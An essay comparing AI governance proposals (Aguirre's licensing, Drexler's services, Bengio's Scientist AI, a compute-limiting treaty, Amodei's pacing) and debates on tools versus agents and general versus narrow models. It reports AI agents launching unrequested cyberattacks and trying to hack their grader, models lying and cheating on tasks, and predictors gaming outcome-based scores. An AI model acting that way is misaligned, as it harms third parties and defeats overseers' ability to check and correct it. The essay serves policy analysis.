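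| Bengio and colleagues | Predictors of any ability; narrow agents; other agents behind a guardrail | Powerful agents that nobody knows how to control | Design of training, guardrails, supporting laws | Much faster science; safer research on superintelligence |
| Tegmark | AI that people can control, for specific goals | AI whose makers cannot show that they control it | Safety standards before release; proofs | Almost everything people now want from AI |

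### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson gives a reason to think the demand for AI that replaces people is partly artificial. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he distinguishes AI that imitates people from AI that helps them do things they couldn't do before. He argues that if an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but only the things they already knew how to make. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from new goods and services.

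He thinks engineers, employers and governments nevertheless favour imitating humans too much. Engineers treat human performance as the target. Employers find it easier to put a machine in a worker's place than to reorganise the work. US tax law taxes labour more heavily than capital, with a top federal rate of 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. He calls the result a trap because workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power, and with it the political influence they would need to change the rules.

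Aguirre also cites economic models in which wages rise with productivity while AI takes over parts of jobs, then collapse once it can do whole jobs. On that view, workers would do better if AI stopped at the level of a very good assistant.

Tax reform would matter most when an employee and a machine cost a firm about the same. Suppose an employee costs $50,000 in wages and another $4,000 in payroll tax, and a machine could do the job for $52,000. The firm buys the machine, but without the tax it would keep the employee. If the machine costs $10,000, the firm buys it with or without the tax, and the cost of a given AI ability has been falling fast. Brynjolfsson's argument favours AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them, but an assistant could still be general, and one that can help with anything is more useful than one that can help only with spreadsheets.

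### Whether a set of services is already general

If some of the services can build new services, the collection as a whole can learn to do any task. That makes it general AI by most definitions, and Drexler agrees that the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", is effectively the "G" in AGI. But he argues that generality itself isn't dangerous, because no single service has to be general, developers can test each one separately, and nothing in the collection needs lasting goals of its own.

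Aguirre accepts this up to a point. He cites Drexler's model as one way to combine limited parts into a general, highly capable system that stays under human control. By his test, such a system would have two of the three properties, as long as people made the decisions. But he worries that a chief executive whose AI gives good advice "over and over again" might eventually do little more than click "yes, go ahead". Drexler expects people to keep making strategic decisions because they have time to evaluate the advice, but time isn't enough if they can no longer follow the reasoning.

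Drexler and Aguirre disagree more sharply about AI research. Drexler thinks basic research could improve itself quickly with very little human involvement, because a better algorithm doesn't affect the world until someone puts it in a product. Aguirre would forbid systems that can improve themselves autonomously. Aguirre's rule makes more sense for anyone who wants development to stop, since better research services would make every kind of AI easier to build, including the kind they fear. Although Drexler thinks nobody needs AGI agents, he concedes that his services would lower the barriers to building them and that somebody will probably build one "unless actively prevented". He hopes that by then other advanced services will provide enough security to cope with it.

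Aguirre's compute cap counts all the computation behind an output, including the training of every model that contributed. If 20 models that each took 10²⁶ FLOP to train work together on an answer, the total is 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the limit. But the count goes back only to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. A company could therefore restart the count by having an employee change one model's output before it goes to the next, and regulators would have to judge whether the changes were significant.

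### Whether a predictor becomes an agent in a loop

A predictor can influence events even if nobody builds an agent around it. Suppose a sound bank would fail if its depositors panicked. If a trusted predictor announces a 95% chance of failure, depositors withdraw their money and the bank probably fails. If it announces 1%, they leave their money in and the bank almost certainly survives. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor gives. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) warns that a predictor scored on actual outcomes could, in principle, improve its score by choosing among such forecasts.

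Bengio and colleagues suggested asking a predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the forecast's influence on the outcome, but people consult forecasters to decide what to do, and a forecast that assumes they heard nothing may be wrong once they act on it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes reporting a set of answers instead of picking one. In the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor works out the effect of announcing each forecast, and separate code chooses among the forecasts using criteria people can inspect. This is an improvement, although somebody still has to decide the criteria.

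A user could easily turn a predictor into an agent on purpose. They could ask which email would be most likely to make a supplier cut its prices, send that email, enter the supplier's reply and ask what to send next. A short program could repeat these steps without the user. Bengio and colleagues describe this danger and propose having a second copy of Scientist AI assess each question or answer, withholding the answer if the estimated risk of harm is too high. They add that technical measures aren't enough and that laws and treaties would also be necessary.

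They would even allow some agents on these terms. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and independent checks and operational controls add protection.

This works only if the people running the system want it to. Anyone who steals the weights can leave out the second copy, and Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove any guardrail they can. Bengio and colleagues also say that the checker must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If other companies keep building stronger agents, the developers of Scientist AI will have to keep up, so their design depends on either limiting everyone else's agents or staying close to the most capable systems.

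The loop also poses a problem for Aguirre's rule that a system may have two of the three properties, because a short program could make a system autonomous when it already had the other two. He anticipated this by counting a system as passive only if it would remain very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification". This keeps his rule consistent but makes it much stricter than it sounds, since few general models with expert abilities would count as passive. He suggests training models that can't plan far ahead, or that avoid questions about what to do, but he admits that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others.

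When he published the scheme in March 2025, its strictest licensing rules applied mainly to systems that nobody had built. The leading models of late 2026 are general, match experts on many tasks and work as agents, so they would probably need the approval he reserves for systems with all three properties. A government that adopted his rules now might therefore have to withdraw products that people already use.

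## Halting by treaty or slowing without stopping

Two other proposals would let people keep the AI models they already use. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a treaty to halt the development of stronger ones, for decades if necessary. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants companies and governments to slow that development without stopping it.

Neither side expects much from a company that stops alone. According to an analysis from Fudan University, an earlier Anthropic report argued that such a company would fall behind its competitors without achieving its safety aims. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument about countries, estimating that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years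 to catch up.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a limited unilateral pause, in which a company stops, then resumes if the others don't follow. But that pause also lasts only if others join.

### The treaty, step by step

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 begins with limits on training. The last column of the table shows how long each run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which matters for the rules on hardware.

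| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of a model from before the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

A developer who wanted to train a model in the middle band would have to use only methods from an approved list and show the code and data to the treaty's technical staff. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the data centre. If the model began to show worrying abilities, the staff could order a pause. They could also make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the ban threshold.

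The limit is stricter for older models because nobody can recall copies of a model once its weights are public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many are public or soon will be. Under the limit, people could keep running these models but couldn't train them much further.

To enforce any of this, governments have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would have to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a facility that inspectors can visit. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and reruns of work that operators had declared to check what the chips were doing.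 Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check.

The sixteen-chip limit is a compromise. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many, and anyone who hid them would need two years to reach the ban's threshold. But small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and that those with 10,000 probably are too, while groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They would rely on sales records, reporting laws and the police to find these small groups.

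New chips are easier to track. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to the data centre.

Members would also ban research that leads towards more capable general models. Methods usually improve gradually, but sometimes a new one makes a large difference at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Verifying a research ban is harder than counting chips, but Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

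Treaty members wouldn't sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the treaty. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, then look for other ways to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements.

The United States and China would run the arrangement through a council in which each has a veto. Each would also make its own checks, since neither is likely to take the other's word.

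### Why the limits are so strict

When Scher and colleagues wrote, the Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained its V3 model with about three times the compute they would allow. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they settled for compute, which inspectors can measure. Given the uncertainty about where the danger begins, they would rather set the limit much too low than slightly too high, accepting the loss of some useful products to reduce the risk that someone builds a superintelligence.

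They also want AI development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. They think the same applies to AI that can do much of AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such AI may already exist, so governments that signed the treaty now might need more intrusive checks than the draft provides.

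Scher and colleagues consider several cheaper plans and reject them:

- Governments could wait for clearer signs of danger. But they might not recognise the signs in time, and meanwhile there would be more chips to find.
- They could register only new chips, which will soon far outnumber the old ones. But a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's total they make up.
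- Owners could declare their chips voluntarily. But Washington would assume that Beijing was hiding some, and Beijing would assume the same about Washington.
- Governments could pause for five years. This might reduce the risk a lot and still not be enough, and they could always end a longer halt early.
- Companies could use AI to solve the safety problem during a short pause. But early systems might be too weak for the work, and stronger ones would bring back the danger.

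These replies are good if the risk is as high as Scher and colleagues think. They argue from a 10% chance of human extinction, a risk no government would accept from a power station. A reader who puts the chance at one in a hundred thousand has much less reason to accept foreign inspectors, a ban on research and decades without better AI.

The treaty's proponents admit that it has serious drawbacks, since the United States would give up its lead and a government could abuse its new powers to monitor people. But they argue that without a treaty, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and that perhaps one to ten people would then control it.

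### Pacing the frontier

Amodei thinks that calls for a delay "made little sense" in 2023. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he explains that two things have since persuaded him that companies must slow down. In the summer, AI began to speed up its own development considerably. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, involving the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

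He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm it, while training continues. His plan has three steps, not necessarily in strict order. First, each frontier company would give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. This would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, the democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, including China's.

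Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and a White House accord has since encouraged other companies to do something similar. The evaluators are there because a company's own reports are selective. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

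The political scientist David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to a comparison between the evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. He argues that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them, and he doesn't think anyone can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

In November, Amodei (2026) largely accepted this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes legislation with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory.

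The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that finishes a significantly better model couldn't use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent a chain of models that build their own successors without people understanding what is happening. He doesn't want to forbid every use of AI in AI research, since companies have used it for years for routine work such as filtering data. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of the wait and has delayed its next big training run.

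To pace AI development, Dario Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, according to Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Both think the government should be able to block a model's release and its use inside the company that developed it.

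Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule.

### Why now and not in 2023

Amodei objects to the 2023 proposals on the grounds that nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or hacking. He writes that studying their safety was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" because they misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

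He is probably right about laboratory research, because it is hard to test a way to prevent deception on a model that can't deceive anyone. But governments could have used the time to write laws, for example, or to register chips while there were fewer of them. And stronger models will always be more informative about the dangers of the next ones, so the same argument could justify waiting again.

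In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) prefers a global pause but wants a backup plan in case nobody can arrange one. Under the backup, which he calls dangerous, the most safety-minded companies would stop at the last possible moment and use their whole lead for safety research with systems on the brink of superintelligence.

### "Both infeasible and undesirable"

In the November essay, Amodei dismisses a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and people can build it safely. All three are mainly reasons not to want a pause. Only the first has much to do with feasibility, and it applies to a pause that leaves China free to continue.

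A week later, Amodei spoke more favourably of a pause that includes China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chances of China joining "very low" and added "but we should try". EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he also doubted such a halt would last, and preferred a mix of national rules and chip export controls.

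On this point he is closer to Scher and colleagues than the slogan suggests. According to Fudan University, Anthropic's earlier report described a workable pause as one that laboratories in several countries begin together, under effective verification. The draft treaty is an attempt to set out terms for such a pause. Three disagreements remain, about how much time safety research needs, how to deal with China, and whether a slowdown would hold any better than a halt.

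### How much time is enough

The disagreement about time comes from different views of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues think the work may take decades. They point out that developers still can't reliably stop models from lying to users or cheating on tasks, and they expect much harder problems once a system is too capable for people to correct its mistakes.

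Nobody can settle this by experiment, because it concerns systems that don't exist yet. But Amodei offers little support for his more hopeful estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, but by Anthropic's own reasoning, stopping would mostly put another company in the lead.

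Even if a year or two is enough, the United States may not be able to gain that much time by itself. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. If the Americans halve their speed, China catches up after a year. The Americans have then taken a year to make six months' worth of progress, so they have gained six months. If they stop completely, China catches up after six months, and the gain is again six months. However they spread out the slowdown, they can't gain more than their lead unless China slows down too.

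The real figure might be somewhat better, because some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones and would have less to copy if the frontier slowed. Still, Lifland concludes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an agreement with China.

He also estimates that if every improved model had to wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. With Anthropic's 14 days, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The delays are modest partly because a company can continue its research with older models while the new one waits.

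The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had likened Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50 km/h when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) raised the slower speed from 50 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

That criticism is fair to the 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment and a first small step. It is less fair to the whole proposal, because a regulator could extend the wait. The comparison to a driver also leaves out other AI developers, and Amodei worries mainly about who else is building AI.

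### Whether China would join

Amodei's plan depends on keeping the American lead, so he wants the US government to restrict China's access to chips. Anthropic has argued that democracies "must lead in AI development" and that their advantage in computing power keeps them ahead. The September essay calls for Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and also proposes global coordination.

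China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the gap.

Scher and colleagues would offer China much better terms. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other under supervision, and China would have the same veto as the United States. Scher and colleagues think that leaders who understood the danger would want such an agreement, and that inspections would make it possible even if members didn't trust each other.

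The ministry's reaction is weak evidence about how China would respond to a treaty, because the ministry was rejecting a plan to slow China down while the United States stayed ahead. But Amodei can reasonably answer that if the United States gives up its lead for an agreement and China then cheats, the United States can't easily get the lead back.

Lifland would take more of that risk. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. The pause would use up some of the American lead, and longer talks would use up more, which would give a government that wanted to catch up a reason to prolong them.

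### Whether a slowdown would hold

A supporter of the treaty can reply that if rivalry makes a halt infeasible, as Amodei argues, it should also make a slowdown difficult, because a company that waits 90 days falls behind one that doesn't wait.

Amodei has a good reply where companies within the United States are concerned. Congress could impose the same wait on all of them, with penalties, and wouldn't need China's permission. A short wait is also less of a burden than a halt, so companies have less reason to evade it. On foreign rivals, Mowshowitz summarises Amodei as saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. That may be true for a delay of a few months, but it is much more doubtful for the year or two Amodei would like.

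Pacing is also harder to define. An inspector can establish whether a training run used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, but it takes judgment to decide whether a model is "significantly" better than the last one or safe enough for its abilities, and the company knows more about the model than the regulator does. Lifland supports letting the government block models but sees no way to avoid disputes over these judgments while the science of risk assessment is so poor.

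The treaty replaces those judgments with a number, but it can't start without a much larger political change. Scher and colleagues therefore propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures between governments. The first stage could include embedded evaluators and incident reports, so a government could adopt much of Amodei's legislation without giving up on a halt. But if Scher and colleagues are right about how quickly AI is advancing, that government would have to move through the later stages fast.

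## Whether general systems outcompete narrow ones

Drexler, Aguirre and Bengio expect limited systems to do most of what people want from AI. Critics answer that people who are free to choose will pick agents over tools and general systems over narrow ones. Companies now sell all of these, so there is evidence on both claims.

### Why tools might give way to agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain tool AI. The program scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. Karnofsky expected very general AI to work this way by default, and thought such a tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

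Gwern Branwen disagrees in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that agents will sell better than tools and be more intelligent.

Systems that act without human approval will sell better partly because people are slow. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each stock trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. The faster the program gets, the more the firm gains by removing the person. Branwen thinks the person's checks also become less useful as programs improve. In chess tournaments that let players consult computers, grandmasters at first chose the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly chose among moves that programs suggested. From around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

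Customers also want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive and would be happy not to drive at all. Branwen mentions that YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one that learned from the longer-term effects of its recommendations. One of the new system's developers called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

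His argument about intelligence is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. If it has to rely on tests run at random temperatures, it may need about a thousand to find the answer to within a degree or so. If it can choose each temperature, it can test the middle of the remaining range every time and needs only ten tests. Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, but became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it try positions that no human game had contained.

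Branwen extends this argument to almost everything about neural networks, including which parts of their input they focus on, how long they work on a problem and how developers design new ones. He also offers a short proof that an agent can't do worse than a tool, since it can always choose to only give advice. But the proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which people who fear agents doubt.

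The commercial argument seems stronger to me. Many of the choices on his list happen entirely inside a computer. A translation program that concentrates on the relevant words makes a choice in his sense, but it doesn't send an email or place an order. A government could allow all such choices and still require a person to approve every action in the outside world. That requirement would be more of a burden where learning depends on real experiments. A scientist can approve ten tests, but not the thousands a day that an automated laboratory might run.

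Branwen accepts that laws and fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, though he adds that "the pressure will always be there".

### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak compares language models to forklifts in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). A forklift has no plans of its own, but a person driving one can lift more than a champion weightlifter. Barak thinks a language model similarly adds intelligence to a person or to another program.

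Barak bases this on how developers trained the models of the time. They spent about 99.9% of the computing power on teaching a network to predict the next piece of text, and very little on turning the result into a chatbot or an agent. Prediction is an efficient way to learn because the right answer is already in the text, so the network gets feedback on every word. An agent may work for an hour and then get feedback only on whether it succeeded. Barak argues that nobody could make trillions of adjustments to a network that way. He therefore expects most of the intelligence to come from training on static data, with agents as a light addition, so that tools and agents would specialize instead of competing.

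Barak disagrees with Branwen less than it first appears. He doesn't deny that people will build agents, and he doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. In the discussion of his essay, another commenter added that competition pushes people to turn predictors into agents, which Barak had already said was possible.

Branwen gives a partial answer in his own essay. He writes that the danger of agent-like behaviour in a tool seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, a 2020 language model, could imitate agents after training only on text. People wrote that text while pursuing goals, so a network that learns to predict the text also learns something about how to pursue goals.

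Since 2023, developers have come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for its o1, o3 and GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months its gains came entirely from training after the prediction stage, mainly from more reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz's *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies data to several large developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning too.

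Reinforcement learning is expensive. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts it with prediction training, which OpenAI scaled up by a factor of a million from 2018 to 2023, producing much of its progress in those years. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that developers need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the benefit of letting a model work 100 times longer on each answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data behind such estimates is thin, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

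Barak was probably right that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining on text. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on, and a network not trained on text would have almost none. Branwen himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. But the share of computing power used by each stage of training turned out to be a poor guide to which stage makes a model useful.

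Branwen was right that companies would sell agents. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion of the old predictions, one user credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like today's chatbots but judged that Branwen was winning, because developers were turning them into agents as fast as they could. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to user demand and investor enthusiasm. The book's authors want AI development to stop, so they aren't saying this to sell agents.

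### Agents with short-term goals

Even if agents outcompete tools, development might stop at agents that work only on short tasks. In *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that most of AI's power will come from such systems. Their category is broad and includes AI that drives cars, trades shares or writes a program on request, but not AI that plans a company's strategy for the next decade.

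Barak and Edelman's main reason is that prediction gets harder the further ahead one looks. A sophisticated weather model is much better than a simple one for the next few days, but for a day several months away neither does much better than the seasonal average. If business and politics are similar, an AI chief executive would have little advantage over a human one with good AI advisers. They add that Swedish men in jobs such as medicine scored higher on army cognitive tests than chief executives did, which suggests that raw intelligence isn't the main thing that makes a leader successful.

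If they are right, a country could limit long-term agents and use only short-term systems without falling far behind. By their definition, the week-long software tasks that the leading models can now finish still count as short-term. But a long-term agent could have advantages other than foresight. It could run a company day and night, read every message its employees sent and respond within seconds. A firm might want that even if the AI predicted the next decade no better than a person would.

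### Specialists and generalists in finance and medicine

Many people once expected narrow systems to perform better than general ones. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry in a prize competition about the future of AI, offers a bet that a thousand different narrow networks would beat one general system at any real business or military objective, given equal data and computing power. It argues that the general system would take longer to train and check, and would have to run an enormous network for every small request. It therefore predicts that companies will prove they can build AGI and then never use it.

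A thousand narrow networks would have to divide the training compute that a single general system could use. If the total were 10²⁶ FLOP, an equal split would give each network 10²³, about a two-hundredth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. A network for contracts and another for medical notes would each have to learn English with that amount, while a general system would learn it only once.

The same entry claims that a network with frozen weights can't carry out a plan because it can't remember which steps it has finished. Today's agents get around this by writing down what they have done and reading the notes before the next step.

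Finance provided an early test. In 2023 the data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights, on a collection of text that was about half financial. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared it with general models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. BloombergGPT kept a small lead at picking out names in financial documents. GPT-4 was probably a much larger model, so this comparison can't separate the effect of generality from the effect of size, though that distinction would hardly matter to a bank choosing between the two.

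Medical researchers have made fairer comparisons by testing general models against versions of them with extra medical training. Google's MedGemma is one such version of Gemma 3, so any difference between the two should come from the extra training. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested them on real photographs of wounds that the models had not seen before. Neither version of MedGemma did better than Gemma 3. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, ahead of all the medical models. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests whether models can judge the quality of medical papers, also found that MedGemma and Gemma 3 performed about equally. In several other pairs, the general model did better than its specialized version.

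Specialized training can even make a model worse in its own field. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a small general model from Meta's Llama family with UltraMedical, a version trained further on medicine. UltraMedical did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about the terms. The extra training had made some of the parts of the model that respond to jargon too influential, without reorganizing what the model knew.

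Specialised models do beat general ones on some tasks. *MEDSYN* (2026) tests how well models diagnose complex cases from several kinds of evidence. In cardiology and respiratory medicine, the medical models averaged 64.1%, compared with 60.0% for the leading companies' general models and 46.2% for other general models with ten times as many weights as the medical ones. This is probably because training on medical data teaches patterns that extra size doesn't, such as the link between the shape of a heart trace and a fault in the heart's electrical system. The companies' models had the most even results across the eight specialties tested, which matters to a hospital that treats every kind of patient.

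Small specialized models can also save money. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion weights on German medical text. After this training, one of them won about 3.5 times as often in head-to-head comparisons with a general model with 24 billion weights. It may still have lost most of them, since a rise from 10% to 35% would be an increase of that size. The training also made the models wordier and more likely to mix languages. But a hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers might accept these drawbacks to get a model it can afford to run.

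None of these tests measures what happens to patients. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there is still no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently do better than general ones in everyday practice.

Developers built most of these medical systems by further training a general language model, so it is misleading to call them alternatives to general AI. A company that wants a better system of this kind may therefore wait for a better general model and adapt it, which makes general research more valuable to the company.

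### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of general models overtaking specialists. In 2024 Google DeepMind's best results came from AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two systems built for mathematics. They solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

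A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's general model Gemini each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. OpenAI described its system as a general reasoning model. Although Gemini is a general model, Google had prepared this version for mathematics by giving it a collection of good solutions to learn from.

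General models kept improving. The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054.

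Among the results of 2026, GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score is firmer evidence about generality than the Navier–Stokes proof or the hundreds of results that followed in October. Astra, which nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest level, is a product that people also use for programming and office work, so its score clearly belongs to a general model. The proof and the later results came from unreleased OpenAI models, and outsiders can't compare these models' mathematics with their other abilities. Those models are very likely general too, given how OpenAI has built its other models.

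This counts against Aguirre's hope of getting the benefits of AI from narrow systems. If a government had banned general models in 2024 but allowed AlphaProof, it would have kept the approach that looked best at the time and probably missed most of the mathematics that followed. But nobody has put comparable money into a purely mathematical system since, so nobody knows how far that approach could have gone.

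### Where narrow systems still win

AlphaFold is still the standard example of a successful narrow system. DeepMind trained its second version on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over decades and stored in a public archive. The data is precise, plentiful and mostly irrelevant to other tasks, so a general model gains little from learning to predict protein structures itself when it can run AlphaFold instead.

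Similarly, Barak and Edelman point out that recent versions of Stockfish, a program that only plays chess, beat engines trained like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. Stockfish runs on an ordinary laptop, and nobody needs it to do anything else.

A narrow program can also be more reliable. A calculator gets the same sum right every time, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. A language model can make a mistake in either job after thousands of successes. Branwen's example suggests that speed may matter most in trading, where a small program can respond before a large network has finished processing its input.

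General systems haven't driven out narrow ones, and I doubt they will. Instead, general systems often use narrow ones. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) describes a medical system in which general language models work with specialist ones and call in a doctor when they are too uncertain. On three clinical tasks, the combination did significantly better than either type of model alone.

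This looks rather like Drexler's collection of services, except that a general model does much of the coordination. Without one, people would have to decide which specialist to ask and how to combine the answers. They could do that, as hospital doctors already do, but slowly, and a firm that used a general model would save their time.

### What customers pay for

Revenue from general models grew rapidly in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to earn $90 billion a year by the end of the year, but the companies were already earning at a rate of $100 billion by July. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined annual rate at $30 billion at the start of the year, rising to $105 billion in August. It notes that the two companies count sales through cloud providers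 differently, which makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI.

You and Bye suggest that coding agents caused the acceleration when they became good enough in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They don't estimate what share of the revenue comes from agents. The timing supports their suggestion, but people were also finding new uses for older kinds of AI, and chatbots had produced a similar jump in 2023 before growth slowed.

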